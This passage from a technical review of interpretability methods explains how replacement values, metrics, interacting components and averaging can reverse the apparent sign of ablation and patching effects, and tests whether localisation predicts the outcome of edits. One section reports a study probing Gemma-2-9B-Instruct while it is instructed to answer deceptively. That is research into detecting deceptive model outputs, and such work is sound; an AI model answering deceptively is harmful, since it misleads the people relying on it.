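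In DETR, deletion raised the competitor's quality by 0.081 more than the exchange did, but deletion's fixed-assignment effect was 0.0050 lower. After rematching, the difference in set utility was no longer distinguishable from zero. In DINO, the local difference was +0.035. The preprint gives only three values for the other four DINO readouts (−0.0077, −0.0066 and −0.0066), so it is not fully clear which value belongs to which readout. It reports that all five DINO intervals exclude zero.

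These differences are nearly as large as the effects of deletion in the main results, which suggests that the exchange had little effect. The reversal may depend on the abrupt way deletion disturbs the attention pattern. Alternatively, the exchange may have been a weaker intervention, since the pairing was approximate and Zhang and Zhang don't claim that the strengths were equal.

In the same comparison, little of the competitor's improvement reached the set score. In DETR, the fixed-assignment difference was −0.0050 and the spillover difference was −0.0051. The focal effect is the first minus the second, so it was only about +0.0001, compared with a local difference of +0.081. This matches the invented image, where the query that improves isn't assigned to any object.

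Zhang and Zhang ran further tests of a broader claim, but none supported it. They varied the strength of the exchange across all 710 images in both detectors, and no intermediate strength met all the conditions they had specified for the local effect, the set effect and the joint reversal. They hadn't recorded how much attention each setting moved, so the link may have been unimportant or the edits may have been too weak.

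A second test used 128 COCO images per detector, and this time they recorded the dose. The differences between the kinds of edit fell within margins they had fixed beforehand, 0.005 for the local effect and 0.001 for the set. These small differences aren't enough to show that the edits are equivalent, because two edits that do almost nothing will also give similar results. The test also required deletion to have a clear enough effect, and it didn't in either detector.

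The COCO test used a different method to choose objects and compared deletion with a baseline instead of the control edit, so it isn't a straightforward failure to replicate. It is still a reason for caution, because the one attempt on new images didn't show the sensitivity to deletion that the test required. In a final analysis of 256 images per detector, Zhang and Zhang looked for a way to turn the finding into a change in training. No candidate met the criteria, and they trained no new model.

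The evidence for the reversal therefore comes from one preprint and one selected set of images. Zhang and Zhang published the results for each image, so others can recompute the statistics, but repeating the edits would require the original images and model weights.

### Could competition between duplicates explain it?

Work on DETR-type detectors suggests a mechanism by which an edit would improve one slot and worsen the set, though Zhang and Zhang didn't test it. According to *DS-Det* (2025), self-attention removes duplicates by lowering the class scores of queries that resemble a matched one. If attending to the leader normally lowers the competitor's class score, cutting that link would leave the score higher. A competitor with an IoU of 0.8 whose class score rose from 0.20 to 0.32 would gain 0.096 in quality, the same as DETR's average gain, without any change to its box.

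The loss could come from the competitor suppressing the leader. *EASE-DETR* (2024) points out that ordinary self-attention treats two queries symmetrically, so each suppresses the other. A competitor that leaves layer 3 stronger could therefore lower the leader's score in later layers. This would fit the many DINO images in which the competitor improved while the prediction assigned to the same object got worse.

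Lee and colleagues provide some support for the first half of this account. They built a final decoder layer in which each query can attend only to queries more confident than itself, the same direction as the link that Zhang and Zhang cut. The detector reached 49.8 AP, compared with 47.7 when the layer used ordinary self-attention. They describe the update to a duplicate as cancelling what is already in its residual stream. This resembles the erasure that McGrath and colleagues found in a language model. The result shows that such links can suppress duplicates, but because Lee and colleagues designed and trained the layer to do this, it doesn't show that the link at layer 3 of an ordinary DETR or DINO model does the same.

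A larger ablation study, *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025), appears to support the opposite conclusion. It randomly zeroed between 5% and 50% of the weights that feed the attention layers in three trained detectors, with 100 random selections at each level. Zeroing these weights in the decoder's self-attention barely affected DETR and even slightly improved its classification score. DINO was more sensitive. The paper suggests that a trained DETR may not need this part of the decoder.

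Their scoring method makes that conclusion doubtful. Before computing the classification score, they matched the damaged model's boxes to the real objects again and excluded unmatched detections. A model that started producing three boxes for every dog would not score lower as long as one of them was good. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the model avoids duplicates, which is what self-attention is supposed to help it do. The closest counterpart in Zhang and Zhang's study is the rematched effect, which was also close to zero in DETR and clearly negative in DINO.

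The duplicate explanation could be tested in the same two detectors. If it is right, the competitor's gain should come mostly from its class score and very little from its box. Holding the competitor's output to the leader at its control value in all later layers should also eliminate the leader's loss. This test is similar to freezing the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which showed how much they had been restoring.

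## Which measurement choices can change the sign?

Zhang and Zhang's utility ignores duplicate boxes while average precision penalises them, so the same edit could raise one score and lower the other. In experiments on language models, more choices can change the sign of an effect, even though the model stays the same. These are the replacement value, the metric, the set of components changed together and the set of inputs averaged over.

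Researchers often measure the local and global effects of an intervention with different procedures, so the two effects can have opposite signs even when no later component responds to the intervention.

### What replaces the component

Suppose a component's activation is 3 on one prompt and averages 4 over many prompts, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the margin. Zero ablation changes the margin by −3, because it removes the component's whole output. Mean ablation changes it by +1, because it raises the activation to its average. Both numbers are correct, but they measure the effects of different interventions.

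No later component responds in this example, so the direct effect equals the total effect under either replacement. Someone could still report a reversal, because direct logit attribution assigns the component +3, which suggests that removing it should lower the margin, but mean ablation raises the margin by 1. The apparent reversal comes entirely from comparing a contribution measured from zero with an ablation measured from the mean. In a linear case like this one, zero and mean ablation disagree in sign whenever the activation lies between zero and its mean.

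Resample ablation adds randomness. If the two possible donor prompts have activations of 2 and 6, the margin changes by −1 or +3. The average change is +1, as with mean ablation, but the sign of a single result depends on which donor is drawn.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that any replacement deletes information about the input and may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The false information can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or put the model in a state it never reached in training. They want a component's importance to reflect only the effect of the deletion.

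Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the same constant for all inputs. Gradient descent finds the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest, on average, to the full model's. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage by this measure. Resample ablation, for example, uses a randomly chosen constant, and every constant does at least as much damage as the best one.

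On the name-finishing task in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson compared the damage from optimal ablation with that from other replacements. They also checked how closely each method's ranking of components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matching prompt with different names.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
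|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, replacing the output with zero did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant. Most of the measured damage from zeroing therefore came from using zero as the replacement.

Optimal ablation doesn't settle the sign, however. Li and Janson measure damage as distance from the full model's own predictions, so no ablation can score better than the full model. To look for a sign reversal, a researcher would have to insert the optimal constant and then measure the margin. Choosing the constant to fit the correct answers would create a different problem, because the constant could then improve the model by acting as a small learned correction.

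The replacement value doesn't always matter this much. Oskin removed the components with the largest signed contributions and found that the rates at which zero, mean and resample ablation changed the prediction were within seven percentage points of one another. All three methods remove a large contribution. For a more ordinary component, such as Li and Janson's median one, the effect of the replacement can easily exceed the effect of losing the original output.

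### A level or a contrast

The effect of activation patching depends on how the component's activation differs between the two prompts. If the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 5 on the second, and the margin rises by 1 for each unit of activation, patching raises the margin by 2, while zeroing lowers it by 3.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, states the general rule for a simplified model in which components add to a linear readout independently. Let β be a component's weight in the readout and α its activation. The receiver is the input on which the model is running, and the donor is the input that supplies the patch:

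Effect of patching: β(α_donor − α_receiver)

Effect of ablation: −β · α_receiver

The effect of patching a component and the effect of zeroing it don't limit each other's size. Suppose two components each add −0.5 to the margin on the receiver, for a total of −1, and +1 on the donor, for a total of +2. Patching either one into the receiver raises the margin by 1.5, to +0.5, which flips the answer. Zeroing either one moves the receiver's margin only to −0.5 and the donor's only to +1, so neither answer flips. The other component's contribution stays the same throughout, so an unchanged answer after zeroing doesn't show that the model repaired the ablation.

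The formulas stop being exact when removing one component changes another's output. Khemais measured this interaction in 39 ablations of small trained transformers. The simplified model predicted the edited network's behaviour less accurately when the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

The dose axis puts ablations and patches on one scale, where +1 is the component's normal signal and −1 is its signal on the partner statement. For the neuron with an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, zeroing is a dose of −1.5 on the true statement and +1.5 on the false one. On the false statement, zeroing lowers the activation from 1 to 0, further from the 5 that signals "true", so it strengthens the signal it was meant to delete.

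A later component with a slope of −0.4 would then contribute 1.0 more to the right answer on the true statement and 0.2 less on the false one, assuming the relationship stays linear that far.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* finds that mean ablation is close to neutral on average but not for every pair. The dose is inversely proportional to the difference between the pair's two activations, so a small difference can produce a very large dose. If the midpoint of a pair is 3 and the dataset mean is 3.2, a difference of 4 between the activations gives doses of +0.1 and −0.1 on the two statements, while a difference of 0.1 gives +4 and −4. With resample ablation, the dose depends on the donor.

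### Logit, margin, probability or loss

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared metrics for activation patching in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2024). The raw logit of the correct token, the metric closest to the component, is the most misleading about the sign of an ablation's effect.

An ablation can raise the correct token's logit while reducing its lead over a rival token, mainly because of the final normalisation. Suppose the correct token scores 6 and its rival 5 before normalisation, which divides both scores by 1. An ablation lowers the correct token's score to 5 and also shortens the residual stream, so the normalisation now divides by 0.8. Both logits become 5/0.8 = 6.25. The correct token's logit has risen by 0.25, but its lead has fallen from 1 to 0.

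Oskin removed increasing numbers of components and measured how often the predicted token's raw logit and its margin over the strongest competitor changed in different directions. The table gives this disagreement rate for the median and the worst number of components removed. The last column gives the number of times the median drop in the raw logit became smaller as he removed more components.

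| Model | Typical logit of predicted token | Sign disagreement, median | Sign disagreement, worst | Drops that became smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 12.3 | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| GPT-2 small (124M) | −77.8 | 39% | 45% | 4 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 5.3 | 30% | 40% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 23.6 | 5% | 17% | 0 |

In the released GPT-2 small, the changes in the raw logit and the margin had opposite signs almost half the time. In all four models, the median drop in the margin grew steadily with the number of components removed.

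GPT-2's typical logit is −77.8, which may explain why its raw logits are so unreliable. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the logits can share a large offset without affecting the model's predictions. If the offset is −80, a 1% change in it moves every logit by 0.8, which is more than many components contribute.

The margin removes a shared offset but doesn't fully remove the effect of normalisation, because dividing every score by a smaller number also widens the gaps between them. If the ablation in the example had lowered the correct token's score only to 5.9, the margin before normalisation would have fallen from 1 to 0.9. Dividing by 0.8 would then give 1.125, so the reported margin would have risen. Rescaling can therefore change whether the lead appears to have grown or shrunk, although it can't change which token leads. A second measurement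 with the normalisation scale held at its original value would reveal this effect.

The choice of rival token can also change the sign of an effect on the margin. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 2, the chosen rival has 1 and a third token has 0. An ablation lowers the chosen rival's logit to 0 and raises the third token's to 3. The margin over the chosen rival rises from 1 to 2, but the margin over the strongest rival falls from 1 to −1. The correct token's probability among the three falls from 67% to 26%.

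Probability avoids this problem because it takes every token into account, but it compresses changes near 0 and 1. If an ablation lowers the correct token's logit by 2 relative to all the others, a probability of 50% falls to 12%, a drop of 38 percentage points, while a probability of 0.1% falls to 0.014%, a drop of less than 0.1 points. The sign is right both times, but almost any threshold or rounding would hide the second effect. This matters most when the model already gets the answer wrong in the starting run.

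An ablation can appear to help when measured by the correct token's average probability but hurt when measured by average loss, where the loss on each prompt is the negative log of that token's probability. Suppose the ablation raises the probability from 50% to 90% on one prompt and lowers it from 10% to 1% on another. The average probability rises from 30% to 45.5%, but the average loss also rises, by 0.86, because the tenfold drop on the second prompt outweighs the gain on the first.

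KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't indicate which way an ablation moved the output. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, an ablation that raises the correct one to 73% gives a divergence of 0.12, and so does one that lowers it to 27%. KL divergence is still useful for measuring how much a component matters.

A researcher who infers a component's effect from its output weights alone can also get the sign wrong. In the gated MLPs of many recent models, the activation that multiplies a neuron's output vector can be negative. Oskin found that 47–48% of the components carrying a prediction in Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama-3.2 1B had negative activations. When he amplified these components, their effects matched the direction of the output vector only 4–11% of the time. Once he took the sign of the activation into account, 96–97% of all edits in the two models moved the expected tokens.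 GPT-2 small doesn't have this problem because almost none of its neurons have negative activations on the predictions they carry.

### One component or several

A component's effect also depends on what else the researcher has already changed. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads with their outputs on a prompt that had three unrelated names. Replacing all 26 heads in the name-finishing circuit lowered the margin by about 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The larger intervention lowered the margin less on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs.

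The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the difference. Replacing them lowers the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been replaced, so they switch from favouring the correct name to favouring the wrong one.

For any two groups A and B, the joint effect is

effect of A and B = effect of A + effect of B + interaction

Effects here are measured as falls in the margin. The outside heads' own effect is 1.44, and adding the interaction of −2.52 gives −1.08, which is their effect once the circuit is removed. In general, changing A first reverses the sign of B's effect when the interaction has the opposite sign to B's own effect and is larger in size.

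The same thing happens with single heads. This table shows how much the margin fell when Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced one head, first in the intact model and then with the three name movers already replaced. A negative number means the margin rose.

| Head | Intact model | Name movers already replaced |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 (copy suppression) | −1.25 | +0.27 |
| L11H2 (backup) | −0.36 | +0.24 |
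| L10H2 (backup) | +0.05 | +0.31 |

L11H2 appears to hurt the task when tested alone but to help when tested after the name movers. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 had about the same effect in both conditions, with interactions of at most 0.02, although the original study had also classed them as backups.

Testing every pair would still not be enough to predict the effect of a large intervention. The exact formula for a group's effect has an interaction term for every subset of two or more components, and the 26 heads in the circuit have about 67 million such subsets. Most of these terms may be tiny, but we can't confirm that from single-head measurements.

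The agreement between noising and denoising also depends on the altered prompt. When that prompt only swapped the two names, the two methods' rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.92. When it used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51. The swapped prompt still repeats a name, so patching heads that help detect the repetition has little effect. L5H5, an induction head, ranked second under noising with unrelated names but was not in the top 26 with swapped names.

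Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, gives an example in which the effect of removing a layer changes sign with the stage of training. A language model repeatedly rewrites a ring of tokens, and the experiment measures how often a one-token difference between two copies of the ring spreads. In a fully trained Pythia-410M with its early attention layers removed, the difference spread in 18% of runs, and removing one more layer raised this by up to 33 percentage points. At an earlier stage of training, the starting rate was 58%. Removing one layer lowered it to 40%, and removing a different one raised it to 78%, whereas removing either layer from the fully trained model raised the rate.

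Vera Zúñiga concludes that each extra ablation moves the rate partway towards a middle value, so the sign of the change depends on where the rate starts. A ring of rewritten tokens is very different from ordinary text generation, but the problem is general. A score near the bottom of its range has little room to fall, so most changes to it will be increases.

### Deleting and swapping the same component

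Khemais's formulas predict that ablation and patching will often disagree about which components matter. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) tested this by applying both methods to the same parts of GPT-2 small. At the final token, they either zeroed the output of an attention or MLP layer or replaced it with that layer's output on another prompt. They chose the other prompt from the ten most similar to the original in margin and in the layers' direct contributions.

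For each kind of intervention, they squared the change in the margin, averaged it over 500 prompt pairs and divided by twice the variance of the intact model's margin. They then subtracted the zeroing index from the swapping index:

δ = swap index − zero index

A positive δ means that the wrong content moves the margin more than no content does.

On factual questions, the first MLP layer had a δ of +0.103, and its swap index was 2.31 times its zero index. By those figures, swapping typically moved the margin by about 0.60 standard deviations, and zeroing moved it by about 0.40. In one example, GPT-2 small correctly completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". After Guo and colleagues swapped in the first MLP's output from the prompt "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer fell from first place to 95th.

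The swap was much less disruptive when the donor prompt was about the same kind of fact and only the subject differed. The swap index was 0.081 in that case, compared with 0.172 when only the relation differed and 0.214 when both differed. The first MLP at this position therefore seems to carry information about what kind of answer the prompt requires. Of the 24 layers compared, it ranked first under swapping but only 9th under zeroing, 11th under direct logit attribution and 13th under the gradient method AtP*.

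The swap ranking also worked better in a practical test. When Guo and colleagues kept only its two top-ranked layers and zeroed the other 22, the model answered correctly 70.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% when they kept the top two layers from the zero-ablation ranking.

On the name-finishing task, δ for the first MLP was negative, so zeroing the layer moved the margin more than swapping did. On factual questions δ was positive, and it was still positive (+0.067) when mean ablation replaced zeroing. The same layer can therefore appear to carry content on one task and play a general role on another.

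The sign of δ does not show whether an intervention raised or lowered the margin, because δ is computed from squared effects. δ is positive when a swap raises the margin by 2 and an ablation lowers it by 1, and also when the swap lowers it by 2 and the ablation raises it by 1. A change in the sign of δ between tasks therefore does not mean that the effect on the output changed direction.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, face a similar problem with absolute values. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing different numbers of two symbols and measured how the numbers changed its preference between two answer words. They call this change the count effect. They then looked for small sets of heads that pass two tests:

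shrink = 1 − |count effect after ablation| / |original count effect|

match = 1 − |original count effect − effect of patching| / |original count effect|

Shrink is high if zeroing the heads removes the count effect. Match is high if patching the heads, by replacing their outputs with their average outputs from the other count, reproduces the effect. Li and colleagues use both because zeroing may simply disrupt the model, and patching may change the answer even if other heads could have preserved the effect without these.

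Shrink and match can each give the same score to effects with opposite signs. Suppose the original count effect is 2. Shrink is 0.5 whether ablation reduces the effect to +1 or reverses it to −1. Match is −0.5 both for a patch that moves the preference by 5 in the right direction and for one that moves it by 1 in the wrong direction.

Which set of heads scores better can depend on whether shrink or match is measured. When all of one symbol came first, a search that considered both tests found a single head with a shrink of 0.906 and a match of 0.974. When the other symbol came first, the search used the maximum of 12 heads and reached a shrink of only 0.655 and a match of 0.759. For that ordering, choosing 12 heads by their direct contributions gave a better shrink, 0.704, but a worse match, 0.648.

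When Li and colleagues patched eight heads chosen for one ordering in another ordering, match ranged from −0.84 to +0.89. They caution that a negative match doesn't necessarily mean the answer moved in the wrong direction. They also report the two directions of patching separately, because an average of 0.70 could come from 0.95 and 0.45.

### Averages and thresholds

The average effect of an ablation can have the opposite sign to its effect on most prompts. For example, if an ablation lowers the margin by 0.1 on 90 prompts and raises it by 1.5 on the other 10, the average change is +0.06.

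A component's average effect over prompts depends on the mix of prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, a study of *H. pylori* stomach infection in which alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older ones. The average over everyone would then depend mostly on the ages of the people in the sample. For a head like L10H7, which helps and harms individual predictions almost equally often, a different selection of text could easily reverse the sign of the average.

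Vera Zúñiga suggests checking whether the spread of the individual results is larger than the change in the average that the researcher wants to explain. If it is, the average depends mostly on what the researcher chose to average over.

The average local and global effects can also have opposite signs even when the two effects have the same sign on most inputs. Suppose an ablation has a local effect of −1 on each of ten prompts, and a global effect of −0.1 on nine of them and +2 on the tenth. The average local effect is −1 and the average global effect is +0.11, although the signs differ on only one prompt. The best way to report this is to count the inputs with each of the four combinations of local and global signs.

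Those counts need a threshold, because the sign of an effect close to zero means little. Suppose the true global effect is −0.05 and its estimate, based on randomly chosen donors, has a standard error of 0.1. The estimate will be positive about 31% of the time, and if the local effect is clearly negative, each positive estimate will look like a reversal. A threshold of 0.2, or two standard errors, would cut the rate of these false reversals to below 1%.

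The threshold should reflect both the noise and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Zhang and Zhang's threshold of 0.0001 does not obviously reflect either. A zero ablation on a fixed prompt has no sampling noise, but an effect of 0.0001 can still be too small to matter. Raising the threshold removes cases where the two signs agree as well as reversals, so the share of reversals can go up or down. Reporting the result at several thresholds would show whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

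Readers need to know the following before they can interpret a reported sign:

- the value that replaced the component's output and, if it came from another input, how the researcher chose that input
- whether the local and global effects used the same replacement and the same inputs
- which other components had already been changed or held fixed
- the metric, the rival token if there is one, and whether the final normalisation could respond
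- the layer, token position or output slot where the researcher took each reading
- whether a positive number means that the score rose or that it fell
- how many inputs showed each combination of signs, at what threshold and with how much noise

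## Does finding the right component tell you what editing it will do?

Many researchers look for the component behind a behaviour because they want to change that behaviour. They may rewrite a fact in the model's weights, steer the model by adding a vector to its residual stream, or switch off a learned feature. Most tests have found evidence against the natural assumption that the component that matters most is also the best place to edit, though some edits have done almost exactly what their designers predicted.

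### Tracing facts and rewriting them

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising, in 2022 to find where a model stores facts. A researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject in a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability comes back.

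On average, early-to-middle layers had the largest effects, so Meng and colleagues chose an MLP layer in that range for their editing method, ROME. It adds a rank-one matrix to the layer's output weights:

W′ = W + abᵀ

The vector b responds to the subject of the fact, and the layer then adds the vector a to its output to produce the new answer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked fact by fact whether tracing predicts where an edit works. They traced 652 facts through the MLP layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that completes all of them correctly, and used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at each of nine layers. The correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding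 the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% of the maximum at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance that the layer explains therefore probably comes from failures at the last layer, with little other variation for tracing to predict.

Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with three editing methods besides ROME and with four other goals, including erasing a known fact and strengthening it. Across all combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship between tracing and edit success was strongest when the edit had to make the model recall a fact despite the same noise that tracing uses.

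Causal tracing and editing results can differ because tracing finds activations that carry enough information to restore an answer, while an edit only has to make the model produce a new one. Tracing measures a change in the final output, so the mismatch isn't a failure to predict a global effect from a local measurement. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers have built up, but they don't test this.

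### Sign errors that resist steering

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) ran a similar test with steering, using solutions to maths problems that are wrong because of a single sign error. In one determinant problem, Qwen-2.5-72B did all the arithmetic correctly but wrote a minus where it needed a plus, and answered 323 instead of 83.

They collected such errors from five models on two tasks, 4×4 determinants and integration by parts. They replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and used the logit lens to track, layer by layer, how far the written sign led the other one. They then used direct logit attribution to identify a few late MLP layers that contributed most to this lead.

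To steer the models, they subtracted a "minus" direction at those layers and counted how many minus signs became plus signs. They fixed the layers, the direction and the pass criteria before scoring the held-out cases. The table gives the results at the highest steering strength, with both batches of data combined. An error counts as late if the lead peaks in the last quarter of the layers.

| Model | Late errors, determinants | Minus signs flipped, determinants | Minus signs flipped, integration |
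|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 4% |

A random vector of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs, so the effect is specific to the chosen direction. On held-out cases alone, the flip rate ranged from 4% to 93%, but the 93% comes from only 14 cases.

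Agarwal and colleagues call Phi the best-localised model and the least steerable, but their measure of localisation only records that the decision comes late. In Phi, about 15 late MLP layers together write the sign. On determinants, the written sign leads by a median of 17.8 logits, and replacing the fifteen largest contributors with their averages lowered that lead by only 1.34. If localisation meant that few layers write the sign, Phi would probably rank last, and its resistance to an edit at a few layers would be less surprising. Adjacent-layer correction, in which a layer removes part of what the previous one wrote, may be another reason steering often needs large pushes.

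The paper also proposes that steering works on layers that always push towards minus and fails on layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen. Its results don't fit this explanation well. Llama has the clearest amplifier and Qwen the clearest fixed push towards minus, yet steering flipped more signs in Llama on both tasks.

Even a successful flip doesn't mean the edit repaired the error. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the same subtraction to Llama's correct determinant solutions, it broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction represents "minus" whether or not minus is right, so testing the edit only on errors would have made it look like a repair.

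### Truth probes and sparse features

A linear probe is a direction w in activation space, chosen so that the projection w·h of an activation h separates two kinds of input, such as true and false statements. A probe can be accurate even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which parts of a truth probe affect Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's answers when the model is instructed to answer deceptively.

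A sparse autoencoder split the activations at layer 20 into features. This second network was trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. Each feature has a fixed direction d and an activation f that varies with the input, so switching it off means subtracting f·d from the residual stream.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features once by how closely d aligned with the probe and once by the gradient of the margin between "True" and "False" with respect to f. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings, so the "shared" set in the table comes from longer lists.

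| What was removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features shared by both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The probe direction affects the output, but the features most aligned with it account for little of that effect. In a companion test, removing the 16 most aligned features shifted the probe's reading more than three times as much as removing the shared set, but flipped only half as many of the model's answers.

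Features that move the probe can also affect the output. Another set of 16, chosen for both alignment with the probe and activation, shifted the probe's reading more than any other set and also flipped the most answers, 17.6%. Alignment alone is misleading because it doesn't measure how strongly a feature fires. Removing a feature that is perfectly aligned with the probe but never active changes nothing.

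Removing more features didn't always flip more answers. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the shared features, the percentage of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126. The last 30 features had the opposite effect on the margin, so removing them undid most of the earlier flips.

The flips also didn't make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. All these results come from one layer of one model, so the percentages may not carry over to other probes.

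### When a feature score can predict an edit

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a general reason why scores based on a feature's natural behaviour can fail to predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose two features have the same activation on every prompt in a dataset, and the output always equals that activation. The model might compute the output as f₁, f₂ or 2f₂ − f₁, and all three would fit the data perfectly. Raising f₁ alone by 1 would change the output by +1, 0 or −1, respectively.

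Sometimes the average edit moves the activations in a direction in which the observed activations don't vary. Researchers have proved that the data then don't determine either the size or the sign of the first-order effect, unless something else restricts what the model might compute. No correlation, probe or other statistic computed from the data can determine them either, but a researcher with access to the model can get the missing information from its gradients.

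They also break down the error of a linear probe. Let ρ be the change that the probe predicts for an edit, and α the edit's first-order effect, which is the edit multiplied by the gradient and averaged over prompts. Then

ρ − α = s + c − e

The term s is the difference between the slope the probe fits across prompts and the model's average local slope. The term c arises because a feature's natural variation comes with other changes that the edit doesn't make. The term e is the covariance between the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it. This covariance matters for ablations because a feature's activation differs from prompt to prompt.

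Experiments on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models tested whether gradients and probes could predict the direction in which the output changes when a single feature is switched off. In cases where the output changed, gradients gave the right sign 91–97% of the time, and probes only 17–35%. The probes probably did worse than chance partly because they read only the last token. If a feature is active only at earlier tokens, they predict zero change, which is counted as wrong whether the output goes up or down.

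The truth-probe study used gradients differently and had less success. Editing the 16 features with the steepest gradients flipped only 5.4% of answers. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the average size of the gradient, ignoring its sign and the feature's activation. Guo, Li and Chen multiplied the gradient by the actual edit. The first method would rank a feature with a steep gradient and zero activation highly, but the second correctly predicts that removing it has no effect.

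### Patches that open a new pathway

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction to have a particular effect, rather than taking one from a probe. It learns a direction along which copying one prompt's activation into another changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

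Their smallest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input, but no later component uses it. The second is always zero, but changing it would affect the output. The third varies with the input and affects the output.

Suppose x is 1 and the patch comes from a run with x = 5. Patching h₃ changes the output to 5, as expected. Patching along an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ also changes it to 5. The two runs differ along this mixture only because h₁ differs, but the patch spreads the difference over both units, adding 2 to each, so the hidden units become (3, 2, 1). This patch looks just as successful, although neither unit normally carries the signal to the output.

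Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small's name-finishing task. They trained a direction in an MLP layer between the heads that signal a name's position and the name movers that use the signal. Patching along this direction lowered the margin by 46.7% on average, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%.

The layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity can't affect its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that doesn't affect the output, the direction's effect fell to 13.5%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which is good evidence that this kind of patch doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned.

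A direction in the residual stream at the same depth passed their checks. Patching it reduced the margin by 140.7%, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the name movers, and patching the whole stream reduced the margin by 123.6%.

They also find that intervening along one direction of an MLP layer's neurons can closely approximate a ROME edit, but the approximation fails if the part of that direction that the output weights ignore is removed. So a rank-one edit could rewrite a fact through a layer that played no part in recalling it, which would explain why tracing is such a poor predictor of where ROME works.

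Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as reflecting how the network represents information. They argue that the test for an illusion would also classify the genuine direction in the small network as one. If they remove the part of the h₃ direction that the output weights ignore, the patch changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

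This calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than before. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. But the same happens with the mixture of h₁ and h₂, so the rescaled test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial, because rotating its coordinates turns the misleading direction into the genuine one.

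Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the learned direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts. Makelov and colleagues consider a shift of nearly half the margin large for one component, because several components usually contribute to the same signal. The two groups disagree mostly about what counts as an explanation. Both accept that patching one direction in a layer can change the output in a way that patching the whole layer does not, so the effect of patching a direction doesn't by itself show what the layer contributes in normal use.

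### How training inflates the effect

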